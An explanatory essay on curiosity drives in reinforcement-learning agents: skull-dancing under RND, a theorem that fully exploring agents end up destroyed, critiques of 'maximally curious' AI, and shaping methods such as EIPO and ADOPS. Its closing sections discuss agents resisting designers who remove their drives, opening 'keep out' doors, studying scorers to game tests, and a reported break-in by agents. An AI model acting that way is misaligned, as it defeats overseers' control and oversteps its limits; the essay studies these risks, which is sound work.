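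The researchers noticed that once an agent had collected all the task reward it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving between laser gates, and getting on and off disappearing bridges. They called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behavior in another game, *Pitfall!*.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" describes an agent that repeatedly jumps over a moving skull in the game Montezuma's Revenge. The paper suggests that dangerous situations may stay novel because they are difficult to reach, so the agent's past experience contains few of them. Random network distillation (RND) does not count visits, but a reward equal to one divided by the square root of the visit count illustrates the effect. If the agent has stood on safe ground 10,000 times and been in midair over the skull 100 times, another moment on the ground earns a reward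 of 0.01, while another moment over the skull earns 0.1, ten times as much.

The training setup may have contributed too. The agent's task return ended with each game, but its intrinsic return continued into the next one. After dying, the agent therefore had to spend some time in familiar rooms, but it could still find novelty later. A real robot that falls off a bridge may be too damaged to continue.

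This observation describes how agents behaved, but it doesn't include a measurement of how often they did it or how many lives they lost as a result. It also doesn't show the agent giving up its task, since the behavior began when there was little more task reward to get. Still, it suggests how a drive for novelty could be dangerous outside a game. People avoid near misses in factories and on roads, so these events are rare in the record. An agent rewarded for finding rare events would have a reason to seek them out unless something else in its objective penalized them.

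Researchers still treat this as a problem. In 2025, Forbes and colleagues described it as a version of the noisy-TV problem in which an intrinsic reward draws the agent toward risky behavior. The 2018 paper also contains a purer version of that problem. Agents rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation scored only 400 in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They went back and forth between two rooms, because the game sometimes repeats an action at random and an agent near the boundary can't predict which room it will be in after the next step. These agents wasted time but didn't seek out danger, so different reward formulas produce different kinds of failure.

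### What happens to an agent that tries everything

An agent may also explore dangerously without any drive at all, simply because its designer wants a guarantee that it will eventually find the best way to act. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved how bad this can get. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

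- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. In every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position, with probability 1.
- The true environment is one of these computable environments. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts the future so that the weights on all future rewards have a finite sum.
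- The true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no sequence of actions has an expected discounted reward that approaches the maximum of 1. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as such rewards don't fill almost all of the future it cares about.

It follows that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to some situation in which a fixed, computable way of acting would cause the event within a set number of steps, with a probability above some fixed minimum. A program must also be able to detect the situation from the agent's record.

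The researchers' main example is the agent's destruction. Either the agent is destroyed, or it reaches a point after which it never again has a recognizable opportunity to destroy itself with even a fixed small chance of success. They call an agent in the second case incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it was unable to destroy itself. The word may not always fit, since an agent could also meet the definition if someone made its surroundings extremely safe.

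The proof uses the same idea as Lattimore and Hutter's example of the actions "up" and "down". Suppose a robot has pulled a lever five times and received no reward. In another computable environment that has looked the same so far, the sixth pull leads to a reward of 1 at every step from then on. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, so it has to pull the lever again. The same argument then applies to the seventh pull. The agent therefore tries every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. The assumption about heaven matters because an agent that already received almost the maximum reward would lose nothing by ignoring the lever.

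Now suppose that each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the robot. The robot has a 37% chance of surviving 100 pulls and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. As the number of pulls grows without limit, its chance of survival approaches zero.

The same argument covers any event that could show up in the agent's record, including a fire that harms people but leaves the agent intact. For agents that approach the best possible reward only on average over time, the researchers prove the slightly weaker result that the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that opportunities for it no longer make up any fixed share of the agent's steps.

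The theorem concerns how much an agent explores, not why. One asymptotically optimal agent uses Thompson sampling and has no novelty term in its objective. Two others, BayesExp and Inq, explore in bursts to seek information. The theorem applies to all three because they all explore enough. It doesn't apply to an agent whose curiosity drive becomes too weak to keep it trying everything. It also doesn't apply directly to KL-KSA, which is designed to seek knowledge rather than task reward.

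It does not apply to AIXI either, because it can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action either never gives a reward, or gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to "never" and 1/4 to the reward being available from the start, and it uses a discount factor of 0.9. On a scale from 0 to 1, always taking the safe action has a value of 0.5, while trying the uncertain action once at the start has a value of 0.5875, so the agent should explore at the start. But if it tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try then has a value of at most about 0.455, so the agent stops exploring for good.

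Cohen and colleagues think this kind of stopping, which earlier looked like a flaw in AIXI, seems reasonable given what happens to agents that never stop exploring. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, and so accepted a small chance of missing out on something wonderful.

The theorem shows that a designer cannot demand eventual optimality in every computable environment and also expect the agent to avoid permanent disasters that remain within its reach. It doesn't show that a robot with an ordinary exploration bonus will soon destroy itself. The theorem sets no deadline for disaster. If an agent tried the lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, its hundredth pull would come at about step 6 × 10^29, and the agent might easily outlast its designers.

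### Would a curious AI protect people?

Some people have hoped that curiosity itself would make an AI safe. In July 2023, Elon Musk said he wanted his new company, xAI, to build a "maximally curious" AI that would try to understand the universe. He expected such an AI to favor people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", and added that "Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars". He called this the best idea he could come up with for AI safety. Scott Alexander quotes these remarks in his blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk's views and xAI's plans may have changed since then.

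Musk preferred making an AI curious to programming morality into it, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI trained to be good could become the opposite, a reversal that people online call the Waluigi effect.

People are complicated and hard to predict, and a living civilization keeps producing things that nobody has seen before. So an AI that wanted to learn about the world would have a reason to keep people around, while an AI interested only in parcels would not. Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, but argues that it can't be the whole plan for making one safe.

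It isn't enough for Earth to be more interesting than Mars, because a maximally curious AI would compare Earth as it is with everything else it could make or learn using the same matter, energy and time. If free people yielded 1,000 bits a day and an experiment that used up their planet yielded 1,001, the AI would choose the experiment unless something else in its goals counted against it. People also don't have to be happy to be interesting. Alexander points out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely benefits the flies. An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer and use the other half as a control group.

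A curious superintelligence might also lose interest in people. Alexander gives the example of scientists who set up colonies of contented rats, learned what happened, and went back to other experiments. This is the earlier problem of the ten objects, except that people are now the objects and their safety depends on never running out of novelty. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, get rid of the originals, study simulations of them, and then move on to something else. On the If Anyone Builds It website, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* similarly argues that a superintelligence devoted to truth would be lethal, because happy, free people are not an efficient means of producing truths.

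Nobody knows enough about superintelligence to be sure of these predictions. Simulations might miss things that only real people would reveal, and a careful AI might keep a civilization intact for a very long time in case it had overlooked something. But people's survival would then depend on what the AI's research found. Musk's argument works only if free and healthy people always remain the best available source of information, and he gives no reason to expect this.

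The idea that curiosity might be a sufficient goal for an AI predates xAI. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) uses the compression reward described earlier to explain curiosity, art, science, music and jokes. He presented the principle at the 2009 Singularity Summit, in a talk that The New Atlantis (2009) covered live. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Schmidhuber proposed it there as the goal for an AGI because it would lead the machine to do science and make art.

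Yudkowsky objected from the audience that science is not the best way to earn this reward. An AI could build a device that encrypts a very regular stream of 1s and 0s with a secret key, shows the AI the result, and then reveals the key. Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros. Without the key, the encrypted stream looks random and takes about a million bits to store. With the key, the AI can describe it as "a million zeros, encrypted this way", which might take 1,000 bits. The AI earns a reward of 999,000, compared with 980 for finding the pattern in the blinking light. It can then repeat the process with a new key.

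The trick works only if the AI cannot break the code. An ideal compressor with unlimited computing power would find the short description without the key, so getting the key would bring it no progress. But Schmidhuber defines interest for an observer with limited computation, which includes every real machine, so his definition allows the trick. A designer could rule out encryption, or instead reward information gain, which in its ideal form gives nothing for learning a randomly drawn key, but other loopholes might remain.

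Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, accepts the narrower point that some things count as interesting under Schmidhuber's definition but don't interest people. He adds that people also like rewards to come in a form that keeps them from getting bored too soon, and that this often matters more to them than compression progress. Yudkowsky's objection is part of a broader position, summed up in the title of his 2011 paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. On this view, people value discovery along with kindness, freedom, friendship and much else, and an AI that strongly pursued only one of these could produce a future that people would find worthless or horrible.

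Even if some perfect definition of curiosity would protect people, a designer would still have to get an AI to adopt it. Alexander imagines training an AI by rewarding it whenever it seems curious. The AI then discovers lost Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune, but several different goals could explain this behavior. One is a desire to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which a powerful AI could satisfy by emptying the solar system. Another is curiosity only about things that already exist, which might lead the AI to stop people from having children.

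The example of the atoms depends on the difference between wanting to learn and wanting to be certain. If each of ten objects in a room is equally likely to be in any of four places, a robot has 20 bits of uncertainty about the room. It can remove that uncertainty by finding the objects, or by throwing everything into an incinerator so that it knows the room is empty. A reward for being certain about the room favors whichever is easier. The two desires may lead to the same behavior as long as the robot can't destroy the objects.

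Alexander admits that this difficulty affects every plan for giving an AI a goal, not just Musk's. He also doubts that the Waluigi effect is common. He notes that if it were, curiosity would offer no protection, because a curious AI could flip into one that hated anything interesting.

Alexander's most practical argument is that people should first build an AI that follows instructions. They can then tell it to be as curious as possible, and tell it to stop if the results are bad. An AI whose only final goal is curiosity has no reason to obey an instruction to stop unless stopping would help it learn. The argument assumes that people can build an AI that reliably follows instructions, which Alexander says researchers had not yet managed in 2023.

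## Limiting or removing curiosity, built in or learned

If an agent's curiosity can be dangerous, its designer needs ways to weaken or remove it. The difficulty depends on whether the curiosity was built in or learned, and on how much training the agent has already had.

### What the designer can see and change

A built-in drive is easy to find because the designer wrote it. The program calculates the bonus separately from the task reward, so the designer can record how much bonus each action earns. If a warehouse robot earns most of its bonus near a moving crane, the designer can see this in the records and lower the weight β or set it to zero.

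Setting β, the weight on the novelty reward, to zero immediately changes the behavior of an agent that plans every action by calculating future reward. But many agents act on estimates they formed during training, which still reflect the old reward. Suppose a robot's estimate of the return from opening unmarked doors is 0.5 too high for the task alone, because it includes past novelty rewards. If training has ended, setting β to zero does not change the estimate, and the robot keeps opening doors. If training continues and each opening corrects a tenth of the remaining error, the error falls below 0.05 after 22 openings. The robot may still overvalue kinds of doors it does not encounter during this extra training.

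Learned curiosity has no novelty-bonus weight β for a designer to adjust. Some training methods have settings that affect it, such as the credit that Jiang and colleagues gave for later attempts, but changing them doesn't affect an agent after training. The designer has to infer the agent's curiosity from its behavior. If a robot stops opening unmarked doors after the first 50 lead to empty closets, it was probably estimating how useful each look would be. If it keeps opening them, it may have a habit or a liking for new rooms, or it may still expect the next door to be different.

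More training can reduce learned curiosity. In the study by Ye and colleagues, ordinary task training nearly halved the share of its surroundings that one model discovered, although this effect was not intended. But extra training may only teach the agent an exception. Suppose an agent has learned to try slot machine B at the start of every 100-round game, and its designer retrains it on one-round games, in which trying B is a mistake. If the agent can see how many rounds remain, it may learn to avoid B in one-round games but still try it in long ones. A test that used only one-round games would then suggest that the curiosity was gone.

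Learned curiosity can also be unsafe in places unlike those used in training. If every door in the simulated buildings was safe to open, training gave the robot no reason to treat a door marked "keep out" differently. It might keep exploring after exploration has stopped being useful, much as goals in NARS can drift from their original purpose.

Before training, a built-in drive is much easier to limit than learned curiosity. The difference is smaller after training, because the designer has to check for habits the drive left behind, using the same kinds of tests that learned curiosity requires.

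### Fading the bonus out

The simplest way to limit a built-in drive is to reduce its weight to zero during training. From then on, the objective contains only task reward, so the best policy for the objective is also the best for the task. The agent may still not find that policy in the remaining training time.

Forbes and colleagues tested this method in Montezuma's Revenge by steadily reducing an RND bonus to zero over the first half of training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. By contrast, the language models trained by Dai and colleagues did better when the bonus disappeared during training. The results may differ because language models often solve problems without a bonus, whereas task rewards are rare in Montezuma's Revenge.

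In 2022, Chen and colleagues found that agents with a fading bonus did better than standard RND agents across a large set of Atari games. But their results suggested that agents in some games needed more exploration late in training, which a steadily falling bonus cannot provide.

A fixed schedule also lowers the bonus regardless of how much the agent still has to learn. The slot-machine agent that looks only one step ahead tries machine B if the bonus is above 0.3. If the bonus starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.01 each round, it reaches 0.3 after 20 rounds. The agent will then ignore a similar machine added in round 30, even with thousands of rounds left to play. This could be a serious disadvantage for an AGI, which would keep meeting new things. A target range like the one in OpenPsi avoids this problem by tying curiosity to the agent's current needs instead of the time.

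### Making the task a constraint

Chen and colleagues proposed another method, which allows curiosity only if it does not lower performance on the task:

maximize: task return + intrinsic return

subject to: task return = best possible task return

Among the policies that do the task as well as possible, this rule selects the one with the most intrinsic reward. Curiosity would therefore not reduce task reward if this selection were done perfectly.

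The difficulty is that designers rarely know the best possible task return. The practical algorithm, called EIPO, trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses it as a benchmark. The curious policy learns from this reward:

reward = (1 + α) × task reward + intrinsic reward

The algorithm raises α, which makes the task count for more, when the curious policy gets less task reward than the benchmark, and lowers it when the policy gets more. The two policies take turns collecting experience, and the algorithm uses data from one to estimate how well the other would do. These estimates are reliable only if the two policies behave similarly.

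In the small world with the distracting red dots, α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, while the agent searched for the task reward. After about a million steps, α rose and the agent concentrated on the task. Across the Atari games, an EIPO agent had a 0.59 probability of outscoring one with a fading bonus. EIPO's advantage was less consistent in preliminary tests with a different curiosity reward.

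The benchmark gives little protection at the start. Until either policy finds task reward, both score zero, so the curious policy can do anything without falling behind. Even a perfect version of the rule would permit dangerous exploration that did not lower the task return. An agent that had collected all the points it could get could still dance with skulls, and would be encouraged to if the skulls gave it intrinsic reward.

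Forbes and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that EIPO needs extra networks and computation, and that it has no theoretical guarantee of leaving the best policies unchanged. Reward shaping offers such guarantees.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Reward shaping means adding rewards that guide an agent while it learns. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one form of it never changes which policies are best:

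shaping reward = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here s is the agent's current state, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor. The potential φ is a number the designer assigns to each state to show how desirable it is. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses reward when it goes back.

Suppose φ is 10 in a storeroom and 0 in the corridor outside, and γ is 0.9. A robot that enters the storeroom earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. If it leaves at the next step, it earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is −9 after discounting and cancels the gain. If it stays, it loses 1 at every step, and these losses also add up to 9 after discounting. No policy can gain overall from the shaping reward, but the immediate 9 can still encourage a robot to enter when it is just starting to learn.

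Like the terms in LeCun's fixed cost, a potential that depends only on the current state can't tell a first visit from a hundredth, so it can't reward novelty. Lidayan and colleagues therefore let the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced:

shaping reward = γφ(history now) − φ(history one step earlier)

The potential could be the number of rooms the robot has visited so far. Their main theorem is that a bonus is guaranteed not to change the best way for an agent to explore and learn over its whole life if, and only if, the bonus has this form. Any other bonus would make the ideal agent explore badly in some problem.

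The guarantee covers an ideal agent, but a bounded one can still lose reward. Suppose the slot-machine agent earns a bonus of 0.5 when it first tries machine B, and the 0.5 is deducted at the end of the game. For a planner that considers the whole game, the two cancel out and don't affect its choices. An agent that looks only one step ahead counts the bonus but not the deduction, so it tries B even in a three-round game and loses 0.1 on average, just as it would with an ordinary bonus.

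Lidayan and colleagues tested their theorem on meta-reinforcement learning. In each game, the agent had ten pulls across two slot machines, one that paid out 90% of the time and one that paid out 10%. Without shaping, the agent explored too much early in training and only gradually learned to stop. The researchers then set the potential to the number of pulls on whichever machine had paid out first. With this shaping, the agent stopped exploring unnecessarily earlier in training and still learned the best strategy. When they gave the agent the same number directly as a bonus, it kept playing the poor machine if that machine had paid out first, and it never learned the best strategy. So a designer can use shaping to limit learned curiosity as well as to encourage exploration, though only during training.

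### When the agent learns a single policy

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent looks for one good policy instead of a good way to learn. A potential based on its whole history is not guaranteed to cancel out in this case, because one run can raise the potential permanently and the next run starts from there. Lidayan and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for potentials that never fall and have an upper limit. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, after which any policy that maximizes total reward is also nearly the best for the task.

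They illustrate this with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, and γ is 0.9. Pulling a new lever earns 0.9 more shaping reward than repeating an old one. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull earns the same −10 in shaping reward, so the bonus no longer affects its choice. Agents with this bonus tried more levers on average than agents without it, and still settled on the right lever. A different bonus, for variety in the last ten pulls, made agents keep switching between the right lever and the others.

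The researchers also used Mountain Car, in which the car loses 1 point at every step until it reaches the goal. They compared three ways to reward the car for getting farther from the bottom of the valley:

| Reward for distance from the bottom | Result |
|---|---|
| Paid directly at every step | The car learned to avoid the goal and collect more bonus |
| Potential equal to the current distance | The car did not avoid the goal, but it learned no faster |
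| Potential equal to the greatest distance so far (smoothed) | The car reached the goal sooner in training and did not avoid it |

The second potential may have failed because the car has to roll back before it can climb higher, and each time it rolls back it loses the reward it just gained. The greatest distance so far does not fall when this happens.

Shaping can also replace a curiosity reward that distracts agents from their task. In a row of eight positions with a noisy television near the start, agents with a large enough bonus for prediction errors watched the television and almost never collected the task reward at the far end. Lidayan and colleagues replaced this bonus with two potentials, one for how unfamiliar a position was and one for the best accuracy the agent's model had reached so far. The agents then found the task reward faster than agents without a bonus and did not get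 stuck. However, the researchers had set the unfamiliarity values by hand, with higher values farther from the start, so part of the bonus guided the agents toward the task reward.

The guarantee for ordinary learning includes no deadline, so an agent could spend a very long time collecting shaping reward before the potential stopped rising. The guarantee also compares policies only by task reward. If breaking into a locked office is the best way to earn task reward, it will still be the best way after shaping.

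### Correcting the bonus one action at a time

Forbes and colleagues found that older shaping methods worked poorly in Montezuma's Revenge. One method lets the agent keep its bonuses until the end of a game and then deducts them all. Agents trained this way never scored a point. Because of discounting, a later deduction has to be larger to cancel the same bonus. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and a game lasts 1,000 steps, a bonus of 1 at the first step requires a deduction of about 23,000 at the end.

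The researchers' alternative, ADOPS, leaves the bonus alone unless it would change the agent's preferences about the task. The agent keeps separate estimates of its future task reward and its future intrinsic reward. For an action that looks worse for the task than the agent's current policy, ADOPS adds this correction:

correction = min(0, task loss − curiosity gain − ε)

The task loss is how much less task reward the agent expects from this action than from its current policy, and the curiosity gain is how much more intrinsic reward it expects. ε is a tiny number. Suppose looking behind a door would lose 1 in task reward and gain 3 in intrinsic reward. The correction is slightly below −2, so the total expected reward for looking falls just below that of the current policy. If the curiosity gain were only 0.5, the agent would already prefer its current policy, and the correction would be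 zero. A matching rule raises the bonus for an action that is at least as good for the task but that the agent would otherwise reject because it offers less novelty.

This method is less restrictive than potential-based shaping because it lets an agent's total intrinsic reward depend on which actions it chooses. The proof that it preserves the best policies mainly requires that the estimates be accurate and that training not settle on a policy that it could clearly improve by changing its action in one state.

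The first condition is a problem early in training, when the estimates are poor. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a version that introduces the correction gradually while keeping the original bonus throughout. The table compares each method with an ordinary RND bonus in Montezuma's Revenge.

| Method | Final score compared with RND | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Take all bonuses back at the end of the game | No points | Only one run of each version |
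| Take each bonus back one step later | Lower | 0.009 and 0.031 for two versions |
| Fade the bonus to zero | Lower | 0.059 |
| Correct the bonus from the start | Higher | Not reported |
| Introduce the correction gradually | Higher | 0.038 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The gradual correction did best, but the researchers tested it in only one game. With the gradual correction, agents learned faster when the original bonus was halved, which suggests that the usual RND bonus is too strong for this game.

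ADOPS limits the effect of curiosity without removing it. It depends on the task reward to identify bad actions. If opening a door harms someone but does not lower the expected task reward, nothing in the method reduces the bonus for opening it.

### Switching curiosity off after early training

Steven Byrnes suggests that an AGI will need a curiosity drive early in training but that its designers can probably turn the drive off later. He imagines an AGI that already understands the world and itself, and is trying to invent a better solar cell. It has learned from experience that looking for new information and surprises tends to help with inventions, so it keeps doing so through learned curiosity or calculated exploration, without any built-in reward for curiosity.

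This assumes that the AGI has learned why exploring is useful before its designers switch off the reward. If they switch it off too early, the AGI may explore too little and lose abilities it has only partly learned. The falling scores in Montezuma's Revenge might be an example, though a game-playing agent is far less knowledgeable than the system Byrnes has in mind. If the designers wait too long, the AGI may already value discovery for its own sake.

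In Byrnes's own model, all motivations ultimately come from the fixed part of the system that supplies rewards. If that part stops rewarding curiosity and the system keeps learning, the leftover desire for new things might fade, just as a secondary reward loses its effect when the primary reward no longer follows. But an AGI whose training has ended, or one that can protect its current goals from further training, might keep the desire.

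One reader asked Byrnes whether designers could avoid the need for an early curiosity drive by starting with a trained language model. The fixed part of the system could then point to concepts the model already has and give it goals from the outset. Byrnes said he had described a similar plan. But a system built this way might still be curious, because the language model may already have learned exploratory habits, which a designer couldn't remove by setting a weight to zero.

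Another reader wondered whether human curiosity might come from the way the learning part of the brain is organized, in which case there might be no separate drive to turn off. Byrnes replied that learning to make better predictions, which changes what a system knows, is different from wanting to reduce prediction errors, which affects what it decides to do. He thinks signals from the learning part probably help determine the reward, but that it usually makes more sense to count the circuits that turn them into reward as belonging to the fixed part. If designers removed a machine's reward for seeking surprises, it could still improve its predictions from whatever it happened to observe.

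### Would a capable agent keep its drive?

A very capable agent might be able to change its own motivations. MIRI says on the If Anyone Builds It website that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace that drive with a calculation of what information is worth. MIRI reasons that any agent with limited resources can get more of what it wants by using them efficiently. It makes an exception for agents that prefer to explore in an emotional way.

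The exception matters because MIRI also argues that agents judge a change of goals by their current goals. In its example, an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes could correctly predict that it would be glad to have become one that pursued happiness, and still refuse to change because the change would lead to fewer cubes. By the same argument, an agent that values novelty for its own sake has a reason to keep valuing it.

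The robot in the earlier example earns 1 for each step of work and 1.2 for examining each of ten new objects. Over 100 steps, it works for 90 and examines all ten objects, for a total of 102. Without the drive to examine new objects, it would work for all 100 steps and earn 100. If novelty is one of its final goals, it prefers 102 to 100 and keeps the drive. If it cares only about work and examines objects out of a habit left over from training, it counts only the 90 steps of work and would be better off without the habit, which would give it 100.

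MIRI's prediction therefore assumes that the agent can change its own motivations, that calculation is more efficient, and that the agent doesn't value curiosity for its own sake. The opposite prediction assumes that novelty is a final goal and that the agent foresees how the change would affect its future. Either set of assumptions may not fit an agent that training has left with a mixture of habits and conflicting desires.

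An agent that cared only about its task might also keep its novelty bonus until it could plan well enough without it, because a simple bonus sometimes works better than calculation when computation is limited. An agent with novelty as a final goal might replace a crude bonus with careful planning, but use the planning to find more novelty. It would then look less impulsive, although its goal would be the same.

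These differences affect whether an agent would resist its designers. The robot that values novelty loses 2 by its own measure if they remove the drive, so it has a reason to prevent this if it would lose less than 2 by doing so. With an endless supply of new objects, removing the drive would lose it 20. A shaping reward that always cancels out gives a far-sighted agent no such reason, because its total shaping reward is the same whatever happens.

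### Why leaving out the drive is not enough

An agent with no drive for novelty can still have good reasons to investigate things people want it to leave alone. Suppose a delivery robot has 500 deliveries left and sees a door marked "keep out". It estimates a 10% chance that the door leads to a shortcut that would save two minutes per delivery. Looking takes one minute and saves 100 minutes on average, so the robot should open the door unless its objective penalizes doing so. The designer can't solve this by reducing β, because the robot has no β. Methods that preserve the best policy for the task wouldn't help either, because opening the door is part of that policy.

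The designer could add a penalty to the objective, but it would have to be worth at least 99 minutes here, and the next door might hide something more valuable. A firm rule against opening marked doors would not depend on the robot's estimates, but it would cover only the dangers the designer had thought of. People can also control when and where an agent explores, as in AERA's supervised play. Such controls apply whatever the agent's reason for exploring.

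Automatic scoring gives an agent a similar reason to investigate. Suppose an agent expects 40 points out of 100 for honest work, and thinks there is a 30% chance that studying the scoring program will show it how to get all 100. Studying the program then raises its expected score by 18 points, before counting the time it takes. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the research nonprofit METR, examined the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how a test's scoring system worked. This does not establish that they wanted knowledge for its own sake, because agents trying to get a cheat past the scorer would have wanted the same information.
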